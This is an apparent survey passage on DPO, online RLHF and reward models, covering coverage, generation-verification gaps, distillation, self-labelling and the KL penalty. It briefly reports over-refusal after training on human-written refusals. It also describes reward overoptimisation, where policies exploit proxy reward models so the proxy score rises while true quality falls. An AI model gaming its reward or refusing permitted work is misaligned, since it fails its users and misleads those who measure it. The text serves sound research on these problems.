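The three-answer example treats the probabilities as separate numbers, but a language model computes them all with the same parameters, so training on B and C also changes the probability of A. Song and colleagues use this to explain why the chosen and rejected answers often both become less likely during DPO training.

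In their example, the network represents the second of three answers as halfway between the first and the third, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. Suppose labellers compare only the first two and prefer the second. Training then strengthens the features that the second answer has more of than the first, and the third has even more of them. The probabilities might move to 9%, 24% and 67%. The preferred answer has become less likely, and the policy now usually gives the third answer, which nobody has compared. If quality keeps improving in the same direction, the policy has found something better than anything in the data, but if the third answer is bad, training has done harm that can't be detected from the offline pairs.

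### Fresh answers without labels

If offline DPO fails because it doesn't control the policy's behaviour outside the preference pairs, new answers might help even without a reward model to label them. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). At each update, HyPO applies the ordinary DPO loss to the existing pairs and also samples new answers from the policy. It then adds a KL penalty calculated from the new answers' probabilities under the current and reference policies. Raising β in ordinary DPO would not have the same effect, because β only acts through answers already in the pairs.

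On the Reddit task, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 44.4% to 50.5% with a 2.8-billion-parameter one. It also reduced the KL divergence from 45 to 27 nats for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 nats for the larger one. The gains were smaller for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on UltraFeedback, where HyPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

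These results suggest that some of the benefit of online training comes from controlling drift, which requires neither a reward model nor new labels. But HyPO's win rates on summarisation were below those reported for PPO. They were also below the 49.7% and 54.9% that Swamy and colleagues later obtained with carefully tuned offline DPO, although the two papers used different judges and training methods. A weak baseline may account for some of HyPO's gain.

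### Is coverage the whole explanation?

Swamy and colleagues accept that poor coverage contributes to the gap with online methods but argue that it can't be the whole cause. Adding a KL penalty to DPO does not close the gap. SimPO, which uses no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks, and online training does better even on tasks where staying near the reference policy matters little. The gap also remained in their own runs, which all used the same DPO penalty.

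The last argument is weaker than it seems, because the penalty had the same formula in both cases but acted on different summaries. In the online runs, the pairs consisted of the policy's own summaries, so the penalty acted on the kind of answer the policy was likely to give. The human comparisons involved summaries from a variety of other models.

Another of their experiments shows how much this may matter. They designed it to test whether reward models do better because they can use more varied data. They replaced the human comparisons with pairs of summaries that the supervised 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote for each post, and GPT-4o picked the better summary in each pair. Offline DPO on these pairs reached a win rate of 56.8%. Online DPO from the same starting point reached 58.8%, and an online round after offline DPO reached 65.2%. GPT-4o was also the final judge, so these figures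 aren't comparable with those for human labels.

Swamy and colleagues conclude that reward models don't need varied data to be useful, because the extra round still added 8.4 points. The 58.8% result is just as informative. When the offline pairs came from the policy itself, the advantage of online DPO from the same starting point fell from 6.4 points to 2.0, which could be noise. They find this unsurprising, because the reward model was only relabelling answers from the same policy that produced the original pairs. But it also means the reward model contributed little until the policy had improved and was writing summaries unlike those in the original pairs. If online DPO won only because a reward is easier to learn than a policy, we would expect it to have a clear advantage in the first round too.

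### Redundant samples and better scorers

Tang and colleagues' view that fresh samples are valuable in themselves doesn't resolve the original puzzle, because the labels on those samples still come from the old comparisons. Swamy and colleagues add that sampling isn't strictly necessary, because with a known reward and unlimited computing power, one could calculate the best policy by working backwards from every finished answer.

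Redundant samples could still make training easier. A Sudoku puzzle with more squares filled in is quicker to solve, even if the original squares already determine the solution. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added the posts from the supervised stage, which nearly tripled the number of pairs that the reward model labelled. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. So labelling more posts adds very little once the policy has trained on tens of thousands. The experiment can't show whether the first batch of fresh samples made training easier.

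An explicit reward model may also rank the policy's new answers better than the policy's own implicit reward would. Swamy and colleagues compared an explicit reward model, DPO's implicit reward and a third scorer, all based on the same models. The third scorer added up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, as the implicit reward does, but left out the reference policy. They measured the likelihood each scorer gave to labellers' choices on held-out comparisons, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

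| Scorer | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Token log-probabilities without a reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Explicit reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

The scorers had the same order of performance when each chose the best of up to 25 new summaries. This held both for summaries from the supervised model and for those from the DPO policy. It fits the finding that explicit reward models are better at ranking new answers to familiar kinds of prompt.

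The cause is less clear. Removing the reference policy closed more of the gap than replacing the sum over tokens with a single score, whereas Razin and colleagues found that removing the reference made little difference. The explicit models also used ten times the learning rate of the others, and likelihood depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order. Swamy and colleagues did not reject this explanation, but they considered it incomplete because it doesn't account for why two scorers trained from the same model on the same pairs should differ.

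### When a reward is simpler than a policy

Their preferred explanation builds on the idea that recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. A task has a *generation-verification gap* if a function that scores finished answers is simpler than a policy that produces good ones.

Suppose a network can represent millions of scoring rules, but only 1,000 are simple, and each rule has one best policy. If reward-model training finds one of the simple rules, reinforcement learning will produce one of only 1,000 policies. Offline DPO can learn any policy that fits the preference pairs, including many that are not the best policy for any simple rule. With limited data, choosing among fewer policies is easier, as long as a good one is among them.

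Swamy and colleagues proved a version of this claim. If the language model can represent the best policy for each simple reward, and reinforcement learning finds that policy, then two-stage training gives the same result as fitting the comparisons directly with only those best policies allowed. They know of no practical way to restrict DPO to those policies without first training a reward model.

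A reward model could help without any new human information by adding an assumption that the labellers' preferences follow a fairly simple rule. If the assumption is right, it makes up for missing data. With unlimited comparisons, the assumption would no longer be needed, and the gap between using a separate reward model and direct preference optimisation should disappear.

The explanation holds only if a simple reward exists and training finds simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. The second condition is needed because the reward model in these experiments was as large as the policy, so it could have represented equally complicated functions. There is a good deal of evidence that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, but researchers still disagree about why.

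To test whether scoring summaries is simpler than writing them, Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the reward model. When the 6.9-billion-parameter policy wrote the summaries, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 25 about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter one. A larger reward model didn't help the 1.4-billion-parameter policy either, while a larger policy did write better summaries. One would expect this if the scoring rule were simple, but also if the number of comparisons, rather than the size of the network, limited how well any reward model could do.

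### Two tasks without the usual gap

If the explanation is right, online DPO should lose its advantage when checking a response is no easier than producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

The first experiment simplified the policy by limiting summaries to two words. Such short summaries need little planning, so learning to write them should be about as easy as learning to judge them. GPT-4o wrote and compared the training summaries. Offline DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%. A further online round raised it to 23.2%, a gain of only 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 points for full-length summaries.

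The next experiment used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many of its words appear, in the same order, in a particular human-written summary. The reward model never saw that human summary, so to predict the score it would in effect have had to memorise the human summary of every post. A model that had memorised those summaries could also write them out, so checking a summary was about as hard as producing one. Offline DPO scored 0.354 on ROUGE-L. An online round left the score at 0.352, while a second pass of offline DPO raised it to 0.358. More offline training could therefore still improve the score, but the online round with the reward model did not.

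Both predictions came true, which counts in favour of the explanation. But other explanations predict much the same results:

- There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the training pairs probably cover more of what the policy might write. The policy also sampled at a low temperature, which makes its answers less varied. Many of its 25 attempts may have been identical, leaving the reward model little to choose between.
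- In the ROUGE-L experiment, a reward model that can't see the human summary is likely to rank new answers poorly, and poor labels would be useless on any explanation. The offline pairs were also the best and worst of 25 summaries from the supervised model. Offline DPO therefore already had the clear contrasts and familiar answers that usually come only with online training.

The two tests show that a reward model doesn't always help. They are less useful for telling whether the benefit, when there is one, comes from an easier search, better coverage or more accurate scoring, because each test changed several of these at once.

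### Ranking routes without finding them

Razin and colleagues' experiment with Hamiltonian cycles seems to be a problem for this explanation, because their DPO-trained model learned to rank routes without learning to generate valid ones.

This contradicts one part of Swamy and colleagues' account. They say token-based scorers are less accurate because they have to learn something as complicated as a generator to fit the training pairs. The scorer in the route experiment did not have to do this, possibly because a model can check a route one step at a time, giving the next point a higher probability when a link to it exists. That may be enough to tell most valid routes from invalid ones, but finding a valid route also means avoiding early steps that lead to a dead end.

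The main claim still holds, and the experiment illustrates it. DPO found a policy that fitted the preference pairs almost perfectly but was useless for producing answers. Besides a good ranking, training therefore needs a step that searches for high-scoring answers and makes them more likely. Online training does this by sampling answers from the policy and reinforcing the best ones.

The search succeeds only if the policy sometimes produces a good answer. If one attempt in 400 gives a valid route, a batch of 25 has a 6% chance of containing one, and over many prompts there would be some for the reward model to reinforce. If the policy does no better than guessing a particular route at random, the chance is about 0.014% per batch. Nearly every pair would then consist of two invalid routes, which even a perfect checker could not usefully label. The generation-verification gap helps most when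 good answers are rare enough that the policy needs guidance but common enough to turn up in a sample. This is true of summaries of Reddit posts but may not be true of hard search problems.

### Later support and what remains to be tested

Shi and colleagues provide the most direct theoretical support by proving that a sparse reward can take less data to learn than the policy that maximises it. Their analysis of online DPO assumes that the labels on new pairs follow the true preferences, so it doesn't cover the situation here, where the labels come from a reward model that has seen only the old comparisons. They also have a different interpretation of one of the cases in which online DPO brought no real gain. They think it shows that online DPO can't help much when the policy is too limited to represent the best answers.

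Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage of online training to grow on tasks that require longer planning, such as extended conversations or work by AI agents. Their experiments covered only summaries of up to 53 tokens and policies of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

A more decisive experiment would start both methods from the same policy, which would generate 25 answers to each prompt. People would compare the best and worst answers for offline DPO, and a reward model trained on those human labels would then relabel the same pairs for a second run. Coverage and contrast would be equal, so any remaining advantage would have to come from the reward model's labels. Repeating the comparison with new answers from the improved policy would show how much of the benefit depends on labelling answers that the original comparisons no longer cover.

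## Uses for a reward model when no online reinforcement learning is run

A single pass of DPO training on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs needs no reward model. A reward model could still help to clean the pairs beforehand or test the policy afterwards, but both uses are optional.

DPO can't use unlabelled answers, such as the 25 new summaries of each post in Swamy and colleagues' experiments, until they are ranked against each other. The rankings can come from people, a prompted language model (usually called a judge), the policy's implicit reward or an explicit reward model.

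### What it costs to rank new answers

Suppose a developer samples 16 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and wants the best and worst answer to each prompt for DPO. The policy has to generate 160,000 answers, or about 45 million tokens at 284 tokens each, the average response length in the preference data that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes. An explicit reward model then scores every answer, which yields 10,000 pairs. Scoring is much quicker than generating because the reward model processes a finished answer in one pass, while the policy needs a pass for every token. Scoring with the implicit reward instead requires probabilities from both the policy and the reference policy for each answer.

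People usually compare two answers at a time. Finding the best and worst of 16 answers this way takes at least 22 comparisons, even if their judgements are consistent, so 10,000 prompts need at least 220,000. At one minute per comparison, that is about two years of full-time work for one person. A language model judge can make the same comparisons much faster. It can also grade each answer separately, which takes 160,000 gradings but produces many ties if the scale is coarse.

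### Filtering labelled pairs

A developer can filter existing preference pairs by training a reward model on some of them, scoring the rest and removing those in which the rejected answer scores clearly higher than the chosen one. The model may have memorised mistakes in its own training pairs, so it is less useful for checking those. The developer can check them with a second model trained on the other pairs.

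Removing every preference pair whose label the reward model contradicts also removes many correct labels. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and the reward model ranks 80% of the pairs correctly, regardless of whether the label is right. It will contradict 26% of the labels: 8% because the label is wrong and 18% because the reward model is wrong. Removing these pairs cuts the share of wrong labels from 10% to 2.7%, but more than two thirds of the removed labels were correct. These correctly labelled pairs are also ones the reward model has trouble ranking, which may make them the most useful for DPO training. Removing only the pairs where the reward model scores the rejected response much higher than the preferred one keeps more of them.

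Developers can filter some preference pairs without a reward model. Llama 3's annotators rated on a four-point scale how strongly they preferred the chosen answer, and the developers discarded pairs with either of the two weakest ratings.

The Llama 3 team used a reward model to filter training examples, counting those with scores in the top quarter as high quality. They also prompted Llama 3 to grade the examples. The two methods often disagreed, and accepting examples that passed either one gave the best recall on an internal test. But accepting more examples can never lower recall, so this result doesn't show how many poor examples were also accepted.

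### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The policy doesn't change. If one answer in five is good, a batch of 16 contains at least one good answer 97% of the time, although the reward model still has to give a good answer the highest score. The developer has to generate 16 answers for every question and keep the reward model running. A larger n also gives the reward model more chances to overrate an answer and select it.

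Rejection sampling does the same selection during training. The policy generates several answers to each training prompt, and the best one becomes an example for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned policy should then need fewer attempts to produce an answer of similar quality. Unlike DPO, this method trains only on the best answer.

### Repeated rounds of DPO

Iterative DPO uses both ends of the ranking:

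1. The current policy generates several answers to each prompt.
2. The reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair.
3. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, often with the current policy as the new reference.
4. The updated policy generates the answers for the next round.

The reward model usually stays fixed while the policy changes, so the comparisons it was trained on become less representative of the policy's outputs with each round. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) addresses this in image generation by retraining the reward model as the generator improves. The model learns to distinguish a set of desirable images from the generator's current output, which requires no new labels. A reward model for answers would normally need new human comparisons.

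The choice of the winning answer seems to matter more than the choice of the losing one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) used reward-model scores to build datasets of different quality. When the chosen answer was always the best available, changing the quality of the rejected answers had no consistent effect on the trained policy. This suggests that a reward model used to build pairs should above all rank the best answers accurately.

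### Recipes that combine a reward model with DPO

Llama 3's developers trained a reward model but did not use PPO. In each of six rounds of post-training, annotators compared two answers from different models and sometimes edited the one they preferred. The developers trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and used it to pick the best of typically 10 to 30 new answers to each prompt, which they added to the data for supervised fine-tuning. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO, mainly on the latest human comparisons.

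The reward model selected examples for fine-tuning, while people labelled the pairs for DPO. Recent comparisons suited DPO better than older ones because they involved answers from the strongest models of the previous round. The developers also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. They modified DPO, for example by adding a loss term that keeps the chosen answers from becoming less likely.

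*Ministral 3* (2026) describes a more recent recipe for Mistral's instruction-following models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the models go through online DPO, in which a reward model picks the better of two new answers to each prompt. The developers report that this matched human preferences significantly better than offline training and helped to prevent answers that never end. The reward model takes both answers as input and predicts which one people would prefer, without scoring each one separately. This works well for two answers, but ranking 16 would take many comparisons.

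A reward model can also be useful for only part of the data. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model trained with supervised fine-tuning and one pass of DPO. Reward-model scores and a method for keeping the examples diverse helped cut more than ten million fine-tuning examples to fewer than 100,000. For DPO, the reward model ranked the policy's answers to writing prompts, while people built and labelled the pairs for instructions with precise constraints. DPO improved writing and open-ended answers but left knowledge and reasoning almost unchanged.

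### Distilling a reward model into the policy

In the recipes above, the reward model's scores serve only to select or rank answers. If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, DPO treats the pair exactly as it would if the gap were 0.1. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, also use the size of the gap. For two answers y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, their loss is

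loss = [r(y₁) − r(y₂) − (β log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)))]²

Distillation trains the policy so that its implicit reward gap between two answers matches the reward model's gap. In the earlier example with β = 1, answers A and C have rewards of 0 and 2. Partway through training, the implicit gap between them was 0.629, so the distillation loss is (2 − 0.629)² = 1.88. This loss falls to zero when the implicit gap reaches 2 and rises if the gap grows further, whereas DPO's loss on a single label would keep falling. IPO is the special case in which every pair has the same target gap.

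Distillation works offline because the reward model scores all the answers once, before the policy starts training. The answer pairs need no human labels. Fisch and colleagues proved that if the pairs cover every possible answer, minimising the distillation loss gives the policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty. The proof requires finite rewards but not the Bradley-Terry model. If the pairs leave some answers out, distillation has the same weakness as DPO.

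Distilling a reward model into the policy also copies the reward model's mistakes, so Fisch and colleagues added a cautious version that uses several reward models. It aims to improve on the reference policy even under the least favourable of them. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and two reward models score the same answer higher, by 3 and 1. With β = 1, the first reward model alone would raise that answer's probability to 95% and the second to 73%, so the cautious policy stops at 73%. If the reward models rank the answers differently, any change would lower the expected score under one of them, so the policy stays at the reference. Training approximates this by matching whichever reward model fits the policy best on each batch, with an extra penalty for moving away from the reference.

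Fisch and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries with a misleading length cue. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons and used it to relabel all the pairs, so that they knew the true reward. The oracle scored the longer summary higher in 61% of pairs. They selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won 20% to 80% of the time. Policies and reward models started from PaLM-2-XS, a small Google model. The oracle also scored the final policies' summaries.

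When the longer summary won at most half the training pairs, every version of distillation significantly outperformed both DPO and IPO, and the five-model ensemble generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the pairs, distillation from a single reward model did best. Adding the extra penalty to ordinary DPO did no better than distillation, so the reward model's targets seem to have mattered.

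Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the problem and trained each member of the ensemble on a subset with a different length bias, an advantage that developers may not have in practice. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain. Since the oracle was itself a reward model, it may also have favoured policies that learned from similar models.

The gains were small on Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had no added bias. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble policy beat the supervised model in 65.8% of comparisons, and DPO beat it in 64.2%. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble policy won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while the policy distilled from a single reward model won and lost equally often. Distillation is therefore most promising when developers suspect that their preference data contain a misleading cue.

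*Apertus* (2025), a report on open Swiss models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, describes a related method that works on single answers. Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO) replaces an answer's score with the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. For answers from the reference policy, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores were, so the normalising constant Z, normally impossible to compute, becomes

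Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

With β = 1, log Z is 0.541. An answer that scores at least as high as 90% of the reference answers has a target log-ratio of 0.9 − 0.541 = 0.359, so training should make it 1.43 times as likely as before. An answer that scores at least as high as only 10% of them should become 0.64 times as likely.

The developers estimated the shares from ten reference answers per prompt, scored by an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. After scoring, training ran entirely offline. QRPO and DPO gave similar results for the smaller model, and QRPO did better for the larger one. The successor described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) was trained with reinforcement learning and then DPO, so the two can be combined.

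Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, use a reward model's scores to set target probabilities for a whole list of candidate answers. The method multiplies each answer's current probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then trains the policy to match the result. In a small test with a 410-million-parameter model and two candidates per prompt, it ranked held-out pairs with 56.0% accuracy, compared with 52.4% for DPO. The researchers call the result preliminary and acknowledge that DPO had no access to a reward model, which makes the comparison uneven.

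### Comparing checkpoints

Developers usually save several versions of a policy, called checkpoints, during training or from runs with different settings. They can compare checkpoints by having each one answer the same held-out prompts and averaging the reward model's scores. Any shift c(x) in the scores that depends only on the prompt then affects every checkpoint's average equally. The reward model should not be the one that labelled the training data, because the policy may have learned to exploit its mistakes.

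The implicit reward can help in choosing between DPO settings. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 settings on customer-service tasks that require a model to use software tools. A positive implicit reward for the chosen answers predicted performance better than ranking accuracy or the gap between chosen and rejected answers. The other two measures do not detect when both answers have become less likely. The check takes little compute, but it requires labelled answers, and the evidence comes from one benchmark.

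### Labels from a judge or from the source of an answer

A language-model judge is the most common alternative to a reward model. The developer gives it a prompt, one or more answers and instructions on what to look for, and it returns a grade or a preference. Lambert notes that strong language models now label most popular DPO datasets. He also warns that such judges tend to favour longer answers and answers that resemble their own.

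The accuracy of language models used as judges varies with their instructions. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested 11 open models as judges on five datasets. Their average accuracy was 72.3% with a standard judging prompt. It rose to 77.7% when they were given a strong reference answer and asked which candidate matched it better. The improvement depends on already having a good reference answer for each comparison.

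A judge's main advantage is that developers can change its criteria without collecting new comparisons. The Apertus team wanted answers to politically and culturally controversial questions to follow Swiss constitutional values, which existing reward models didn't represent. They wrote an 11-article charter and had Qwen3-32B rate how well answers followed it, from 1 to 9. In a survey of Swiss residents, an average of 97.3% of those with an opinion on each article agreed with it. This supports the charter, but not necessarily the judge's ratings. The team tested the judge on answers that Qwen3-32B had made progressively worse, so the test may have missed faults that Qwen3-32B can't detect.

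Sometimes an answer can be labelled as chosen or rejected based only on which model wrote it. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen answers came from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a version with 0.6 billion. This avoids ranking the answers by assuming that the larger model usually gives the better one. According to the theory behind this method, called delta learning, the difference between the two answers matters more than which models wrote them. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that worse rejected answers brought no consistent benefit, although the method may work simply because the larger model supplies good chosen answers.

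Li and colleagues also labelled their safety data by the source of each response. They instructed the fine-tuned model to refuse an unsafe request and paired its refusal with the answer it gave without that instruction. Refusals written by people worked less well. The model assigned their wording a low probability, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other skills.

### Bootstrapping from the implicit reward

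After one round of DPO, the policy can label its own answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, tested this with two models that had already been through DPO on UltraFeedback. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 answers, and those with the highest and lowest implicit rewards became the next training pair. They made two additions:

- They subtracted a penalty for length from the implicit reward. Without it, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. They set the penalty so that the average difference was close to zero.
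- They mixed the new pairs with some of the original UltraFeedback pairs, so that the policy didn't learn only from its own labels. A half-and-half mixture worked best for the Zephyr model.

Each round used 9,600 pairs. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. In the judge condition, the starting model itself graded the answers from 0 to 5.

| Source of the training labels | Zephyr 7B, round 1 | Zephyr 7B, round 2 | Llama 3 8B, round 1 | Llama 3 8B, round 2 |
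|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 13.4% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
| Model as judge | 15.4% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
| Implicit reward | 19.0% | 20.7% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

The models started at 12.7% and 18.2%, so two rounds of self-labelling added 8 and 9 points without new external labels. Results also improved on Arena-Hard, a set of technical problems.

Much of the advantage over the judge came from the length penalty, at least for Zephyr. With the same mixture of data but no penalty, the implicit reward reached 15.9% in the first round, close to the judge's 15.4%. A judge with a length correction might have done as well.

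Chen and colleagues also compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained from the same base model on the same 60,000 comparisons. On 500 pairs of the policy's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time and the explicit model 62.4%. The pairs came from the dataset built in the first round, where the implicit reward had selected its own highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so it could separate them easily. The result therefore may not contradict the evidence that explicit models rank familiar kinds of answer at least as well as implicit rewards do. A fairer test would choose pairs at random from the 16 answers.

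Self-labelling can also amplify the policy's mistakes. If the first DPO training makes confident but wrong answers more likely, those answers get a high implicit reward, are labelled as chosen, and become more likely still. In the next round, the reference is the policy from the round before, so the implicit reward measures what the latest training changed and again favours the habit it just strengthened. The policy's own scores can't be used to detect the mistake, because they come from the same probabilities.

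Chen and colleagues recognise this risk, so they kept some of the original pairs in the mixture. They warn that training can collapse if the first round of DPO produces a poor implicit reward, and they saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds. An explicit reward model can also reinforce its own errors, but its scores don't change when the policy does, so a developer can test it once on human comparisons and know that later rounds will use the same scorer.

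## Why the KL penalty keeps the reward model from being the final judge

Because of the KL penalty, a policy trained against a reward model depends on the reference policy's probabilities as well as the reward model's scores. If the reference policy gives an answer a very high probability, the trained policy may keep giving that answer even though the reward model scores another one higher. This can happen even when every score is correct.

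Another problem is that the reward model always gets some scores wrong. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, including those it overrates, so a high average score is weak evidence that a policy trained to achieve it gives good answers.

### When the reference policy outweighs the reward

In the formula for the best policy, each answer's probability is its reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z. Dividing one answer's probability by another's removes Z, and taking logarithms gives

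log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

Under the optimal policy, the log-ratio of two answers' probabilities is their log-ratio under the reference policy plus the reward gap divided by β. The answer with the higher reward therefore always has better odds against the other than it had under the reference policy. But it is the more likely of the two only if the reward gap divided by β is larger than the reference policy's log-ratio in favour of the other answer.

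In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The reference log-ratio of C to A is ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.916. With β = 4, the reward gap adds 2/4 = 0.5, raising the log-ratio to −0.416. The best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27, so the answers with higher rewards are less likely. C becomes more likely than A only when β is below 2.18.

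Developers often use a β of around 0.1, but the log-ratios of whole answers are also much larger, because they add up over tokens. Suppose the better of two answers starts 20 nats behind, or about 485 million times less likely, which could result from 20 extra tokens at 1 nat each. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 adds 10 nats, so the better answer is still 10 nats behind, or about 22,000 times less likely. To become the more likely answer, it would need a reward gap above 2 or a β below 0.05.

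This comparison of two exact wordings exaggerates the problem, since a user doesn't need one particular wording. If all good answers have a reward of 1 and all bad ones a reward of 0, the same equation holds for the total probability of each group. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a good answer by about 22,000, so a reference policy that gives a good answer 1% of the time becomes one that does so 99.6% of the time. Bad answers remain more likely only if good answers in total make up less than about one in 22,000 of the reference policy's output.

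### Does this break the equivalence with DPO?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same equation. They argue that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if the best policy makes the chosen answer likelier than the rejected one in every training pair. This requires

log(π_ref(chosen)/π_ref(rejected)) > −(r(chosen) − r(rejected))/β

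With Llama 3 8B Instruct as the reference policy, a version of UltraFeedback as the data and β = 0.1, the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs. The reward term averaged 0.20 nats, while the reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.69 nats.

An average reward term of 0.20 nats implies an average reward gap of 0.02. On the Bradley-Terry scale, people would then choose the better answer only 50.5% of the time, so the scores probably use a different scale. Even with a reward gap of 1 for every pair, about 37% of pairs would still be in violation if the reference log-ratios are roughly normally distributed. This is because the reference policy often favours the exact wording of the rejected answer by a wide margin.

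The claim about equivalence doesn't follow, however. In DPO's derivation, the reward gap between two answers equals β times the change in their log-ratio from the reference policy to the best policy, whichever answer the best policy makes likelier. In the example with β = 4, the log-ratio of C to A changes from −0.916 to −0.416, and multiplying that change of 0.5 by 4 gives the correct reward gap of 2. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's average loss is lowest at that gap. With enough comparisons of all three answers, DPO therefore reaches the same policy as reward-based training, including its preference for A. Shi and colleagues prove that both routes reach the optimum when the models can represent it, and their proof doesn't depend on the log-ratio's sign either.

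In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the substitution holds whatever the sign. They argue that the methods differ because DPO's loss on a labelled pair always falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, while the best policy for the RLHF objective has a finite log-ratio that may favour the rejected answer. To prove this, they start from that policy, raise the chosen answer's probability slightly and show that DPO's loss falls.

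This step never uses the failed condition, so it applies equally to a pair on which the reference policy agrees with the labellers. It would therefore imply that the methods differ there too, which contradicts the rest of the theorem. The contradiction arises because the two proofs treat the labels differently. The proof that the methods agree has labels vary as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so the loss has a finite minimum, while the proof that they differ has the same answer always win, so the loss has no finite minimum. Azar and colleagues had already described this problem with unanimous labels, which can occur whichever answer the reference policy favours.

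### What remains of the objection

A useful warning survives: DPO's loss can fall steadily while the policy still makes the rejected answer likelier.

Training also has less effect on a pair as the gap closes. If the chosen answer starts 20 nats behind the rejected one and β = 0.1, the pair's gradient weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12 by the time the two answers are equally likely. If it starts 47 nats behind, about one standard deviation in Yang and colleagues' data, the weight falls to 0.009, so training on that pair may well stall before the chosen answer catches up.

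Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also produces a policy that prefers the rejected answer in these cases, and they call this the optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence. In their view, however, an RLHF developer can trace the problem to β or to the reward model, whereas DPO's loss curve doesn't reveal it. That is a fair criticism of the loss curve, but DPO also has a β to adjust, and a developer can easily record during training how often the chosen answer is more likely than the rejected one.

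Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation, adds a margin to DPO's loss, so training has to raise the chosen answer's probability further relative to the rejected answer's, especially when the reference policy gives both a low probability. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.1% to 26.6%. The benefit was much larger when they first damaged the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the data. Constrained preference optimisation then scored between 24% and 28%, compared with 15% to 17% for DPO. Training also started from the damaged model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a bad reference from that of a bad starting point.

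Reducing the reference policy's influence makes sense when the policy is worse than the labels, but that influence also limits the damage from errors in the reward.

### How the score and the quality come apart

Overoptimisation is hard to study with human judges because measuring it takes many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model instead in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, the *gold* model, as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train *proxy* reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

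As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2 in the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations, and the gain falls to zero at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

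Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons generally led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion parameters, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

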